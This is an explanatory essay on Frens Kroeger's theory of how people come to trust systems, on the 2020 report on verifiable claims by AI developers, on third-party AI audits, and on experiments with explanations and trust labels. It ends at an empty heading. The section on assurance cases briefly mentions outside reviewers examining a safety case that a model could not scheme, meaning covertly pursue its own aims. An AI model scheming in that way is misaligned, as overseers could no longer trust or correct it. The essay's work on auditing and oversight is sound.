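# Frens Kroeger on trust, trustworthiness and verifiable claims in AI governance

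## Kroeger's theory of how people come to trust systems

Frens Kroeger is a social scientist at Coventry University in England who studies how people come to trust, especially how they come to trust impersonal systems whose workings they cannot check. In recent years he has turned to technology and security and has worked with several large technology companies, according to REPHRAIN's *Frens Kroeger* (2023), a staff profile from a British research centre on online harms. In AI governance, his work bears on what would entitle governments and companies to the trust in AI that they ask of the public. One answer is that developers owe the public evidence that they are trustworthy, in a form that outsiders can check. Kroeger endorsed much of that answer in a 2020 report on verifiable claims, which he wrote with 58 others. No known text of his own sets out the whole position, and the theory he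 has developed since 2012 instead addresses how trust in a system comes about in the first place.

### Why governments and companies want trust

Calls for public trust in AI are usually aimed at increasing adoption. In its 2020 white paper on AI, the European Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back wider uptake. In Britain, the Tony Blair Institute and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 3,727 adults and found that 39% saw AI as a risk to the economy, while half had used AI tools in the past year and 26% used them weekly. The resulting recommendations, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *New report calls for decisive government action to help build public trust* summarises, rest partly on a correlation between regular use and both trust and optimism. Trust may lead people to use AI, or use may lead them to trust it, and regular users in the survey were also younger, richer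 and more often male. Many engineers also want to increase adoption. The review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* describes computer scientists who build AI in ways they hope will win trust and so "ensure adoption and drive uptake".

The computing researchers Knowles and Richards (2021) object to this framing in *The Sanction of Authority*. They argue that if trust matters because it sells, then distrust is merely an inconvenience, and whether AI deserves trust matters less than whether consumers can be persuaded or tricked into using it. They also doubt that most people have a choice: "The general public are not users of AI; they are subject to AI." People whose bank or employer runs an algorithm on their file cannot realistically go elsewhere, so their distrust puts little market pressure on anyone to do better.

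### Trust and trustworthiness

The objection depends on the distinction between trust and trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on another party, and to risk being harmed by it, because they expect it to act well. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make a party deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it.

The usual breakdown of trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity comes from a 1995 paper by the management scholars Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, which researchers had cited more than 22,500 times by 2021. Ability is whether the party can do what others expect of it, benevolence is whether it means well by the people who rely on it, and integrity is whether it consistently keeps to acceptable principles. Knowles and Richards find it odd to credit a machine with benevolence, and the scheme fits more naturally when the party is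 the company that built the machine. An AI developer may have plenty of ability and still fall short on the other two.

Trust and trustworthiness can vary separately, so there are four possible cases. Most people trust a spam filter with their email, and the filter mostly deserves it. People can also trust a system that is not trustworthy for the task. In 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers who had filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. In the third case, people distrust a trustworthy system, as would happen if a hospital's radiologists ignored a scan-reading system that was as accurate as they were. In the fourth, people distrust a system with good reason. Amazon dropped a tool it had built to score job applicants after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's", Reuters reported in 2018.

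A successful publicity campaign for AI would help the hospital, but it would also have helped bring Amazon's tool into use. Adoption figures would not show the difference, because each counts as one more system in service. Distrust is also valuable when it is warranted. Alfano and Huijts point out in *Trust and distrust in institutions and governance* that it protects the person who withholds trust and can protect others too.

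The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the general argument well before the current debate about AI, in the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2002 and a 2013 talk. O'Neill held that the aim should be more trustworthiness rather than more trust, because trust in the untrustworthy does damage. O'Neill also wanted people to have evidence simple enough to use in deciding whom to trust. But O'Neill opposed inspection for its own sake, and in the lectures criticized at length targets and audits that distort the professional work they are supposed to safeguard.

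### Trusting what nobody can inspect

Mayer's scheme is based on working relationships, in which colleagues watch one another over months and revise their opinions. According to Knowles and Richards, to apply it to AI, an ordinary citizen would need enough expertise to judge each system, would have to keep paying attention to how it behaves, and would need a real option to refuse it. Few people meet any of these conditions for one system, let alone for all the systems that affect them.

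Sociologists had already encountered the same problem in banking and medicine. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) recounts the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that trust between people grows out of experience and the memory of earlier dealings. Such trust cannot cover a whole economy, so modern societies also rely on system trust, which is trust in an impersonal arrangement. The British sociologist Anthony Giddens wrote of "expert systems", bodies of technical and professional knowledge that lay people depend on but cannot follow in detail. According to *Patient Knowledge and Trust in Health Care*, even those who work inside such systems can hardly understand them, and patients have to set aside what they do not know in order to be treated at all. They trust that the system has its own means of controlling its members' conduct.

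Kroeger extended this account to organisations. Kroeger (2012) argues in *Trusting Organizations* that system trust is diffuse and mostly taken for granted; hardly anyone looks for an alternative to money, for example. A company, by contrast, has a name and competitors, and a customer can test it over a series of dealings and leave. Trust in an organisation therefore falls between trust in a person and trust in a system, and it involves more deliberate thought than system trust.

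The distinction matters for AI because "trust in AI" can mean trust in an organisation or trust in a system. A particular developer is an organisation, and outsiders can in principle check its record. AI as a whole is closer to a system. Knowles and Richards call it "AI-as-an-institution", meaning the rules that developers work under and the means of enforcing them. They think this is the only thing the general public can sensibly trust or distrust. Evidence about one company's conduct helps people judge that company, but it is much less useful to someone who does not know which company's model is processing their loan application.

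### Facework

Giddens suggested that people come to trust a system by meeting its representatives. He called these meetings access points; *Predictors and Extent of Institutional Trust in Government, Banks, the Media* gives the bank teller and the doctor as examples. He used the term facework for what representatives do at these meetings to build trust in the system. He took the word from the American sociologist Erving Goffman, who had used it for the ways people keep up a favourable image of themselves in company.

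Kroeger noticed that almost every study of trust in organisations referred to Giddens's passage but very few analysed it. In *FACEWORK* (2017), his fullest treatment, he complains of considerable confusion in the literature, above all between Goffman's and Giddens's meanings of facework, and offers a formal definition, which Knowles and Richards reproduce. Facework is "the translation of interpersonal trust" into trust in an institutional system. It depends on the conduct of representatives who use their own agency and "are seen to draw on the system's rules and resources" as they devise behaviour that can signal trustworthiness.

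The 2012 paper describes the mechanism in more detail. An organisation has roles and routines for showing that it is trustworthy. A representative acts them out, adding something of their own. The outsider comes to trust the representative as the holder of a role, not simply as a likeable individual. If the outsider also takes the conduct to be typical of the organisation, the trust extends to the organisation. Whatever worked may then become part of the routines for the next representative, who starts with some trust already established.

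Kroeger uses Giddens's three dimensions of social structure to describe the content of these performances. Signification is the language of symbols, such as the white coat that patients recognize a doctor by. Legitimation covers norms and values, and the sanctions that show the institution is serious about them. Domination is power over things and people. Knowles and Richards, following Kroeger, add that people look for coherence among the three and that each can fail. For example, norms lose their force if nobody punishes those who break them. People also trust power more readily when the system restrains it than when they have to rely on the goodwill of whoever holds it.

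They then adapt Kroeger's scheme to AI. Good facework, they argue, would include telling the public which harmful systems a regulator has found and withdrawn, or pointing to documents that outside auditors can examine. Bad facework would include grand promises about what AI will do one day and many certificates that companies have awarded themselves. More surprisingly, they count public explanations of how a model works as bad facework, because such explanations imply that citizens must do the checking themselves. These claims are deduced from theory, and experiments, some of them Kroeger's own, are needed to test whether people respond this way.

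The 2012 paper focuses most on how an organisation's representatives balance script and improvisation, which Kroeger compares to the compulsory figures and free skate in figure skating. Every representative has to do both. Those who only follow the script give little sign of commitment, but if they improvise too much, people may come to trust them and not the organisation. Kroeger interviewed 21 people, senior executives at large British publishers and some of their outside partners, and heard that when a rival poaches an editor, bestselling authors often follow, because they trusted the editor rather than the firm. In another case, trust had extended to the firms themselves, and a publisher and its main printer had trusted each other for sixty or seventy years, longer than anyone's career at either company. The interviews served to establish the basic validity of the ideas in a single industry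 with long personal relationships. They don't measure how often or how strongly trust passes from person to organisation.

The mechanism is most suspect where outsiders judge an organisation by one person's conduct. They often cannot tell what the organisation prescribes from what the individual contributes, so, Kroeger writes, they may credit the organisation with good conduct that owes most to that person's abilities. A frank and competent spokesperson could therefore earn an AI company trust that its internal procedures do not merit, even if nobody lied.

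### Too much trust: the financial crisis

Kroeger's *The development, escalation and collapse of system trust* (2015) uses the financial crisis as an example of how trust in a system can exceed the grounds for it. He describes two spirals. In the vertical one, people who already trust the system come to trust it too much. In the horizontal one, more and more people begin to trust it. The system looks stable while this happens. But people trust a system at a distance, without some of the safeguards they have when they deal with someone they know. That distance allows the spirals to grow, but also makes them liable to collapse. In 2008, banks quickly stopped trusting one another to repay. Hurley reports in *The Production and Reproduction of Trust Violations* that the premium on lending between American banks, over the rate on risk-free government debt, rose fivefold as the crisis began.

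The paper is a theoretical outline that uses the crisis as an illustration, and it does not establish how much of the crash was due to trust and how much to debt or bad loans. Kroeger argues that trying to replace trust with impersonal rules may increase the danger to the system. Before 2008, many investors in mortgage securities relied on the rating agencies' top grades and did not look at the underlying loans. The ratings were supposed to replace trust in the seller, but in practice investors trusted the agencies instead. This argument challenges the hope that audits and certificates will remove the need to trust AI developers, and Kroeger is also a co-author of the report that recommends outside audits.

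### Whether the trust is deserved

Kroeger's theory explains how trust arises, but it does not show that any given instance of trust is deserved. Under the formal definition, representatives must "be seen" to draw on the system's rules. A company with strict internal rules can meet that condition, but so can a company whose rules exist mainly for display, if the display is convincing.

Kroeger is aware of the problem. In the 2012 paper he writes of rules for "being (or appearing) trustworthy", and much of it is about the abuse of trust. Editors keep an author's loyalty for themselves because it gives them influence in the firm. Managers from the newer corporate departments try to replace personal relationships with formal procedures, which leads him to ask who controls trust and what they use it for. He argues that over long periods trusting can become so habitual that nobody notices the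 power it supports, and that those who challenge the arrangement find few allies because trust is so well regarded. The question of who controls trust is quite relevant to AI companies that help write the standards by which others will judge them.

The 2012 paper gives an outsider reasons to be wary but no procedure for telling earned trust from staged trust. It was never meant to provide one, being a work of sociology about how organisations come to trust each other. The 2017 theory partly links trust to trustworthiness, since good facework draws on the structures that actually determine whether the system is trustworthy, but someone still has to find out whether those structures work. Knowles and Richards would give that job to expert auditors with legal powers, and they count a certificate as good facework only if a genuine audit stands behind it. That seems right, but the public would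 still depend on facework, because most people will never read an audit and will know the auditors, too, only through their representatives. The 2020 report starts instead with the developer's own statements and what an outsider would need to prove them false.

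## The 2020 report on verifiable claims by AI developers

By 2020, more than 80 organisations working on AI, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had published ethical principles. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) considered this a useful start because published principles give outsiders a standard for judging a company. But the principles are not binding, and it is often unclear what a company must do differently after adopting them. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a company follows its principles, so they cannot hold it to account when it does not, and some suspect "ethics washing", the adoption of principles for show. Surveys also suggested that much of the public did not trust the leading developers to regulate themselves. Brundage and colleagues concluded that developers should make claims precise enough to test, provide evidence for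 them, and be accountable for them.

### The airline comparison

Brundage and colleagues take aviation as their model. They write that passengers' trust rests on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions that keep flying safe, rather than on a manufacturer's publicity about safety. In Kroeger's terms this is system trust, since few passengers could describe how an aircraft is certified. The report offers no evidence of why passengers trust planes, and many may simply have noticed that planes rarely crash. That omission matters little if the point is what ought to earn trust, but it matters more to anyone who hopes that better evidence will lead the public to trust AI.

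The 2020 report on verifiable claims concedes in a footnote that recent crashes show that even strong safety infrastructure is imperfect. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners had crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Five months after the report came out, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions, its lack of transparency and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), according to the committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). The staff also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging, and that some Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA had failed to alert it to possible safety problems, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led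 to 737 MAX* (2020).

Passengers were therefore relying partly on checks by Boeing's own staff. The comparison still supports outside checking, but the checkers have to be trustworthy too. Airline passengers also have an advantage over AI users, since a manufacturer cannot put an airliner into service without a certificate, while in 2020 most AI developers could release a model without showing anyone evidence of its safety.

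### What counts as a verifiable claim

Brundage and colleagues define verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. They do not require mathematical proof, which researchers can rarely supply for a large AI system. Their examples of developers' promises vary widely in precision. A promise to follow a stated protocol for using data is fairly easy to test against records, but it is hard to imagine what would refute a promise as broad as acting in line with society's interests.

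Brundage and colleagues also use "trust" in a narrow sense. One party trusts another when it gains confidence in the other's claims because of evidence that those claims, or related ones, are accurate. A "trustworthy" developer routinely provides enough evidence for its claims. A company could meet that standard by claiming very little, or by truthfully documenting that its product is harmful. Brundage and colleagues accept that the standard captures only part of the ability, benevolence and integrity in Mayer's account of trustworthiness. A developer's values, its willingness to involve the communities it affects, and the recourse it offers them all bear on whether it deserves trust in the ordinary sense.

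The report gives three reasons for wanting claims that outsiders can verify. People whom AI may harm, and those who represent them, deserve to be able to scrutinise what developers tell them. Users and policymakers who can check developers' claims can also raise their standards for responsible development. Finally, verification may reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety. A developer willing to spend three more months on safety tests may skip them if it suspects that its rivals are skipping theirs. Proof that the rivals are testing would make the delay less likely to put it behind.

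The argument about cutting corners is the most speculative of the three, because proof that a rival is not testing could speed up the race. Verification helps companies keep an agreement to be careful, but they must first make one, which is legally difficult. Brundage and colleagues note that American courts have consistently rejected safety as a defence for anticompetitive behaviour.

### Kroeger's part in the report

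Kroeger is the 43rd of 59 authors. The five lead authors come first, and the others follow roughly in order of contribution. Some wrote or did research, some reviewed a section, and some contributed ideas at a workshop or in later discussions. According to a note on the first page, being listed does not imply endorsement of everything in the report, except for the lead authors. The author list does not show who worked on which section, so it can't be used to attribute any particular argument to Kroeger. His inclusion suggests little more than sympathy with the general approach.

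The project grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019. Kroeger is not on the list of 35 attendees, but he may have joined after the first round of drafting, when the lead authors sought co-authors whose expertise would complement the workshop group's. The original subject was trust in AI development as a whole. The lead authors gradually narrowed it to verifiable claims, partly because outside reviewers' comments made them wary of overreaching. The finished report says that it does not add to the theory of trust, and its short discussion of trust relies mainly on Mayer's scheme and a definition by the sociologist Diego Gambetta.

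### The ten mechanisms

The report recommends ten mechanisms for producing or checking evidence. The four institutional mechanisms are third-party audits, red-team exercises in which testers act as attackers, bounties for outsiders who find bias or safety problems, and sharing information about incidents in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The three software mechanisms are audit trails similar to an aircraft's flight recorder, research into how models arrive at their outputs, and techniques for training models on personal data without exposing it. The three hardware mechanisms are security features for AI chips, precise accounting of the computing power a project uses, and public funding for academics' computing so that they can test companies' claims themselves.

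Several of these mechanisms would strengthen the others. An auditor who knows how much computing power a company has, and how much it reported using on a project, can ask what the rest was for. Some could also mislead. Brundage and colleagues warn that a clear but inaccurate explanation of a model's behaviour would produce unjustified trust. The recommendations are modest. On auditing, for instance, Brundage and colleagues recommend only a task force to research how to conduct and fund it.

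### Claims, arguments and evidence

The report borrows a method from safety engineering, the assurance case, to connect this material to a developer's promises. An assurance case is a documented argument that links evidence to a top-level claim, such as the claim that a nuclear power plant is safe. In some industries, regulators issue a certificate only when the argument satisfies them. The Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework, used in aviation, nuclear power and defence, separates an assurance case into three elements. Claims are assertions about the system, and the writer breaks large ones into subclaims. Evidence includes test results, design records and past performance. Arguments explain why the evidence supports the claim. Anything the writer asserts without justification counts as an assumption, so a reader can see where the case is vulnerable.

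Writers most often leave out the argument, which explains why the evidence supports the claim. For example, the evidence might be that a model gave no dangerous answers to 10,000 test prompts. This supports the claim that the model will not help criminals only if the prompts resemble what a determined criminal would try, and someone has to argue that they do.

An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), older industries expect engineers to keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they retire the system, so one that a company writes for launch and never updates would not meet that standard. Outside reviewers have begun to apply the method to AI developers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a team that examined Google DeepMind's case that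 a model was incapable of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers weighed the evidence, searched for counterclaims and built cases for the opposite conclusion.

As an illustration, suppose that an imaginary developer announces, "We tested this model responsibly before release." Nobody can refute this, because "responsibly" could mean almost anything. A developer that wanted outsiders to be able to check the statement might break it down like this:

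| Subclaim | Evidence | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| The tests covered the main dangers the model poses | A dated list of risks, with reasons for including or omitting each | Anyone with relevant expertise, if the developer publishes the list |
| The model on sale is the one the testers examined | Digital fingerprints of both versions, and a log of later changes | An auditor with access to the developer's systems |
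| The testers made a serious effort to make the model fail | Test logs, the testers' qualifications, and the time and access they had | A second team that repeats some of the tests |
| The results stayed within limits that managers had set in advance | Time-stamped limits and the complete results, including failures | An auditor or regulator |
| Managers with the power to delay release saw the results and acted on them | Minutes, sign-offs and confidential staff interviews | An auditor with access to people as well as files |

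Suppose an auditor then discovers that the developer changed the model's safety filter two days before launch and did not repeat the tests. The second subclaim is false, and even good test results describe a version that was never launched. The third subclaim can never be certain, because a better team might have found something. But it becomes more likely if independent testers repeat the tests and get the same result, and the definition of a verifiable claim requires only that.

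The table also rests on the assumption that these five conditions amount to responsible testing. A critic could accept every row and still object that the developer should have consulted the people the model would affect. The developer's original sentence hid this disagreement, which no test log can settle.

### Third-party audits

The public can see only the evidence in the first row of the table, and only if the developer publishes it. The rest is in private files, and developers have some good reasons to keep it there. It may contain trade secrets, personal data or details that would help someone misuse the system. But developers can also use these reasons as excuses to avoid scrutiny. Third-party auditing, the assessment of a developer's conduct or systems by an independent body, is meant to solve this problem by having an auditor examine the confidential material and share its conclusions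 with the public.

Brundage and colleagues describe four possible forms of third-party auditing. An independent body could audit developers with government backing and the power to impose sanctions. Several government agencies could share the work. Private expert organisations could do it. Or a developer could audit itself and publish some of the results. This last form hardly counts as third-party auditing, and a later paper, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), rejects it as too dependent on the company to give credible assurance by itself. Kroeger is not an author of that paper. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2020 report while at OpenAI and has since founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, as Kahn reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

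The 2020 report calls for "privileged and secured access" for auditors but gives little detail about what they should see. In a 2026 paper, Brundage and colleagues listed what auditors should have access to: the inner workings of models, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team might read documents on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. If a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should count the refusal against it. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor took on the company's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but that is not yet technically feasible.

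#### Who pays the auditor

Access is of little use if the auditor has a reason to overlook problems. The 2020 report relies partly on reputation, noting that companies prefer credible accountants. It also considers licensing auditors, but expresses doubt that one licence could cover so varied a field. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports a large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, suggests that neither reputation nor licensing is enough. The experiment studied private auditors who measured industrial plants' pollution. The auditors needed certification, had to renew it every two years and could lose it for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than the measurements cost.

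All 473 eligible plants in two regions took part. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and had independent technicians repeat a random fifth of the readings without warning. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy. Under the ordinary system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. Duflo and colleagues write in a research summary that auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%, and the plants then reduced their emissions. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

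Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they cannot say how much each contributed. This is a problem for anyone who wants to copy the scheme for AI, because some parts would transfer more easily than others. A central fund could start paying AI auditors right away, but repeat measurements would be harder. Pollution has legal limits and a standard way of measuring it, and a second technician can return a fortnight later. According to Brundage and colleagues, there were still no generally accepted and sufficiently detailed audit criteria for the most advanced AI systems in early 2026. The product may also have changed by the time the second auditor arrives.

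In 2020 Brundage and colleagues left open who should pay for audits, suggesting that the audited companies, large firms in the industry or taxpayers could do so. They also raised the idea of a regulatory market, in which a government sets the outcomes it wants and private bodies compete to design and run the oversight that achieves them. The 2026 paper adds insurers, business customers and an industry levy. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one model, citing a lack of evidence, but they want progress away from direct payment by the end of 2026.

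#### Who audits the auditors

The 2020 report gives governments, civil society and others the job of holding auditors to account, but offers little detail. Brundage and colleagues later proposed an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit body with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw accreditation. They took the idea from the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit, limit an audit firm's dependence on any one client, and require a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers.

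These rules are sensible, but they add another institution that the public has to trust but cannot inspect. Kroeger's account of the rating agencies before 2008 describes what can go wrong, and the FAA's failures over the 737 MAX show that public authorities can fail too. Random rechecks like those used in Gujarat seem a better safeguard than more layers of oversight, because they compare an auditor's findings with the facts.

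### Limits of the argument

Brundage and colleagues present verifiable claims as only one part of trustworthy development. They point out that narrow claims are easier to verify than broad ones, while the public cares mostly about the broad ones. An outsider can confirm a model's score on a safety test far more easily than confirm that the model is safe. Some important claims cannot be verified at all. A developer that follows the report's advice might therefore make narrower and narrower claims, prove every one of them, and tell the public little that it wants to know. Auditors can counter this by judging developers against outside standards as well as their own claims. The 2020 report mentions that option in passing, and the 2026 paper makes it half of the definition of an audit.

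Even when a claim can be checked, people may not check it. Consumers who care about privacy still use products that invade it because those products are convenient or familiar. Brundage and colleagues do not think the burden of checking should fall on consumers anyway. Developers have little reason of their own to be precise, since vague claims are easy to make and nobody can prove them false. Brundage and colleagues found that, in 2026, companies' claims about how well their safeguards work were often still too vague to verify.

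Proof that a claim is false may change nothing if the people harmed by the claim lack the power to demand a remedy. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues write that regulation "will be required" to make developers produce evidence for important claims and to restrict some uses of AI. Yet none of their ten recommendations asks a legislature to impose such a duty. CSER, the Cambridge research centre where two of the lead authors worked, described the mechanisms as voluntary in its launch announcement, *Leading researchers co-author unique report proposing ten mechanisms for more AI developers*. Brundage and colleagues make a good case that trust in a developer should depend on evidence that outsiders can check, but they leave it to lawmakers to make unwilling developers provide that evidence.

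## Experiments on what makes people trust AI

The public may not respond to evidence that outsiders can check, even if such evidence is the right basis for trusting a developer. *Social Explainability of AI* (Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues, 2022) tested part of this question by comparing two ways of explaining an AI system to ordinary people. A technical explanation describes how the system computes its output, while a social explanation describes who governs, certifies or answers for it. The idea of social explanation comes from Giddens and from Kroeger's own work on system trust, and the paper uses the same air travel comparison as the 2020 report.

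### The social explainability study

The researchers first asked 24 members of the public, in four discussion sessions, what they would like to know about systems such as Alexa or face recognition. Participants wanted to know what data a system collects, how well it protects them, how often it makes mistakes, and which laws and bodies control it. They also wanted explanations they could understand and rely on. The team then wrote explanations for online advertising, which is familiar to almost everyone and takes no expertise to judge.

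In the main study, 350 UK adults answered an online survey. Most saw three advertisements, and 40 saw six. Each advertisement came with an explanation of why an AI system had chosen it. The technical explanation listed the factors behind the choice and their weights, such as 25% for the time of day and 20% for search history. The certification explanation was a single statement that the AI "has been certified by the Information Commissioner's Office" (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator. The integrity explanation was a promise: "We value your right to privacy; therefore, we will not pass on your data." The disclosure explanation mentioned an earlier search, such as one for carpentry tools, and added that the company would keep the data for only 24 hours and use them for nothing else.

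One certification advertisement and one integrity advertisement also mentioned an earlier search, so the researchers could compare purely social explanations with ones that included a little technical context. After each advertisement, participants rated from 0 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement) whether they were confident in the system and whether they liked using it for decision-making. The trust score was the average of the two ratings.

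Trust was low, with a mean of 2.32. The type of explanation had no significant main effect (p = .188, above the usual .05 threshold). But the effect of an explanation depended strongly on how people rated their own digital skill (interaction Wald chi-square 40.573, p < .001). Technical explanations produced the least trust among people who rated their skill as only "satisfactory" and the most among those who rated it "excellent". Social explanations, with or without technical context, produced roughly the same trust in every group.

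A second analysis left out the technical explanations. Adding the earlier search to a social explanation increased trust for certification (p = .005) and for integrity (p = .045). Kroeger and colleagues had expected the combination to appeal mainly to people with moderate skills, but scores were slightly higher in all three skill groups. Each of the two mixed explanations appeared with only one advertisement, so some of the difference may be due to the product, which the p-values don't reflect.

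Knowles and Richards had used Kroeger's theory to argue that explaining models to the public is bad facework. The study's results for people with weaker digital skills support their argument, but the most skilled participants trusted the system more when they got the technical details.

Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Advertising is a low-stakes use of AI, and people may want different explanations from a court or a hospital. Participants rated their own literacy, all of them were skilled enough to use an online survey platform, and only about 60 were in the lowest-literacy group. The advertisements were static and the same for everyone, so participants could not judge whether the system worked well. The trust measure was crude because most questions on the established scale ask about reliability and efficiency, which participants could not observe. The technical explanations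 were also longer, which may have put some people off. The study also had no group that saw the advertisements without an explanation, so it cannot show that any of the explanations increased trust compared with giving none.

### A certificate or a promise

The most relevant comparison for verifiable claims is between the certification sentence, which refers to an outside body, and the integrity sentence, which relies on the company's word. The type of social explanation had no significant effect on trust, so the study did not show that a statement of outside certification increases trust more than a company's promise alone.

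It did not show that the two are equal either. A study can easily miss a real difference, especially a small one, and Kroeger and colleagues give no confidence interval to show how large a difference theirs could have missed. They raise the possibility that any social information has the same psychological effect, but leave the question to further research and do not conclude which type works best.

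The test also did not quite compare evidence with assurance, because participants saw no certificate, criteria or findings and had to take the certification sentence on faith too. People might still respond to evidence they could examine, or to a journalist's account of it, even though they did not respond to one sentence under an advertisement.

But if later studies found that a promise wins as much trust as a certificate, companies that only want to be trusted would have little reason to pay for an audit. Kroeger and colleagues warn that explanations can win trust from people who would withhold it if they fully understood the system. Their practical advice fits poorly with this warning, because a company could follow it by making an empty promise. They write about maximising trust among all types of users, and suggest that developing sophisticated technical explanations for the general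 public may be futile if social statements are enough to gain its trust.

### Labels and who issues them

Experiments with certification labels have had mixed results. In an early one, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) used a real Swiss label for digital services, which a company receives after outside auditors check it against 35 criteria. They surveyed 302 adults representative of the Swiss population in age and gender. Each participant chose one low-stakes use of AI, such as route planning, and one high-stakes use, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in the AI for each use from 0 to 100. They then learned about the label and rated the same AI again, assuming it had the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for the high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for the low-stakes ones.

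This design favours the label. Participants rated the same system before and after reading about the label, so they could probably guess what the researchers were looking for. No comparison group rated the system twice without a label, or saw a label the company had awarded itself. Only 55% of participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI.

Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, who strongly preferred auditors with no financial ties to the company. Some worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 thought the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what its name had led them to expect. But support for outside certification is not universal. In interviews about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025), one person wanted a central scheme so that companies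 could not invent their own labels, while another cared mainly that the result was correct.

The reputation of a seal's issuer seems to matter a great deal. Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust*, found that seals generally had no effect on trust in an AI system, but that trust increased when participants trusted the institution behind the seal. This may help explain the null result in the advertising study. Kroeger and colleagues did not ask participants what they thought of the ICO, so averaging could have hidden any benefit among people who respected it.

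People also may not know what to make of a product without a certificate, because it may have failed or the company may never have applied. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, tried a graded label instead, similar to the traffic-light nutrition labels on European food. A hundred people rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants. The higher the grade, the more they trusted the product, the more they wanted to use it and the more they thought it was worth. Their opinion of the brand did not change.

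Products with no label did about as well as those with a middling grade. If labels were voluntary, a company that expected a bad grade would therefore do better to avoid being graded, an option that a compulsory label would remove.

According to a summary by OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, people lose more trust in an unreliable system if it has a certificate, because the certificate raised their expectations. This gives companies a reason not to seek certificates for poor products, but only if users can see the failures, and a person whose loan application a model wrongly rejects may never learn of the mistake.

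### What people look for in an AI company

Most of these experiments concern products, while the 2020 report is mainly about the conduct of developers. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) instead asked 600 people in Singapore to grade imaginary AI companies. They described each company by five attributes with three levels each, giving 243 possible companies. Each participant graded 40 of them. The researchers treated the first 13 as practice, leaving 16,200 grades for the main analysis.

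They could then estimate how much each attribute added to a company's grade. A company at the lowest level on every attribute would get about 2.9 points, and the table shows how much it would gain by moving to the highest level on one attribute.

| Attribute | Lowest level | Highest level | Points gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Gives no explanation of how its technology works | Gives full explanations | 1.82 |
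| Benevolence | Has no vision of the benefits to society and ignores customers' feedback | Has such a vision and uses the feedback | 1.52 |
| Standards | Follows its own internal standards | Follows international industry standards | 0.62 |
| Reliability | Its technology works in standard environments | It also works in a variety of complex ones | 0.14 |
| Data quality | Trains on a small amount of public data | Trains on a small amount of data designed for the task | 0.02 (not significant) |

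Participants preferred outside standards to internal ones, and national standards had almost as large an effect as international ones (0.47 points). This is some encouragement for those who want outsiders to judge AI companies, but full explanations had about three times the effect. When participants had to choose between a company with full explanations and one with international standards, 63% chose the explanations.

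Prissé and colleagues left certification out of the experiment because experts thought it still had little practical meaning. A company can also say it follows a standard without anyone having checked.

The strong result for transparency seems to conflict with the advertising study, in which technical explanations put some people off. The results may differ because the participants in Singapore only learned that the company provided an explanation and never had to read it. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people may expect others in society to evaluate the technology, and plan to rely on those opinions. If so, the public wants companies to be open for much the same reason the 2020 report gives, which is that people with the right expertise can then check them. The experiment did not test this idea, and participants may simply have liked the thought of a company with nothing to hide.

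The low value participants placed on reliability is more worrying. Prissé and colleagues think participants assumed any product would work well enough for their own needs. Reliability here meant only the range of environments a product could handle, so the result does not show that people are indifferent to dangerous failures. The review *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* reports that perceived performance is a key predictor of trust in AI, and that trust declines quickly when people see an algorithm make mistakes. Still, a company in this experiment would have raised its grade far more by promising explanations than by improving its product.

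### Trust among people who already use AI

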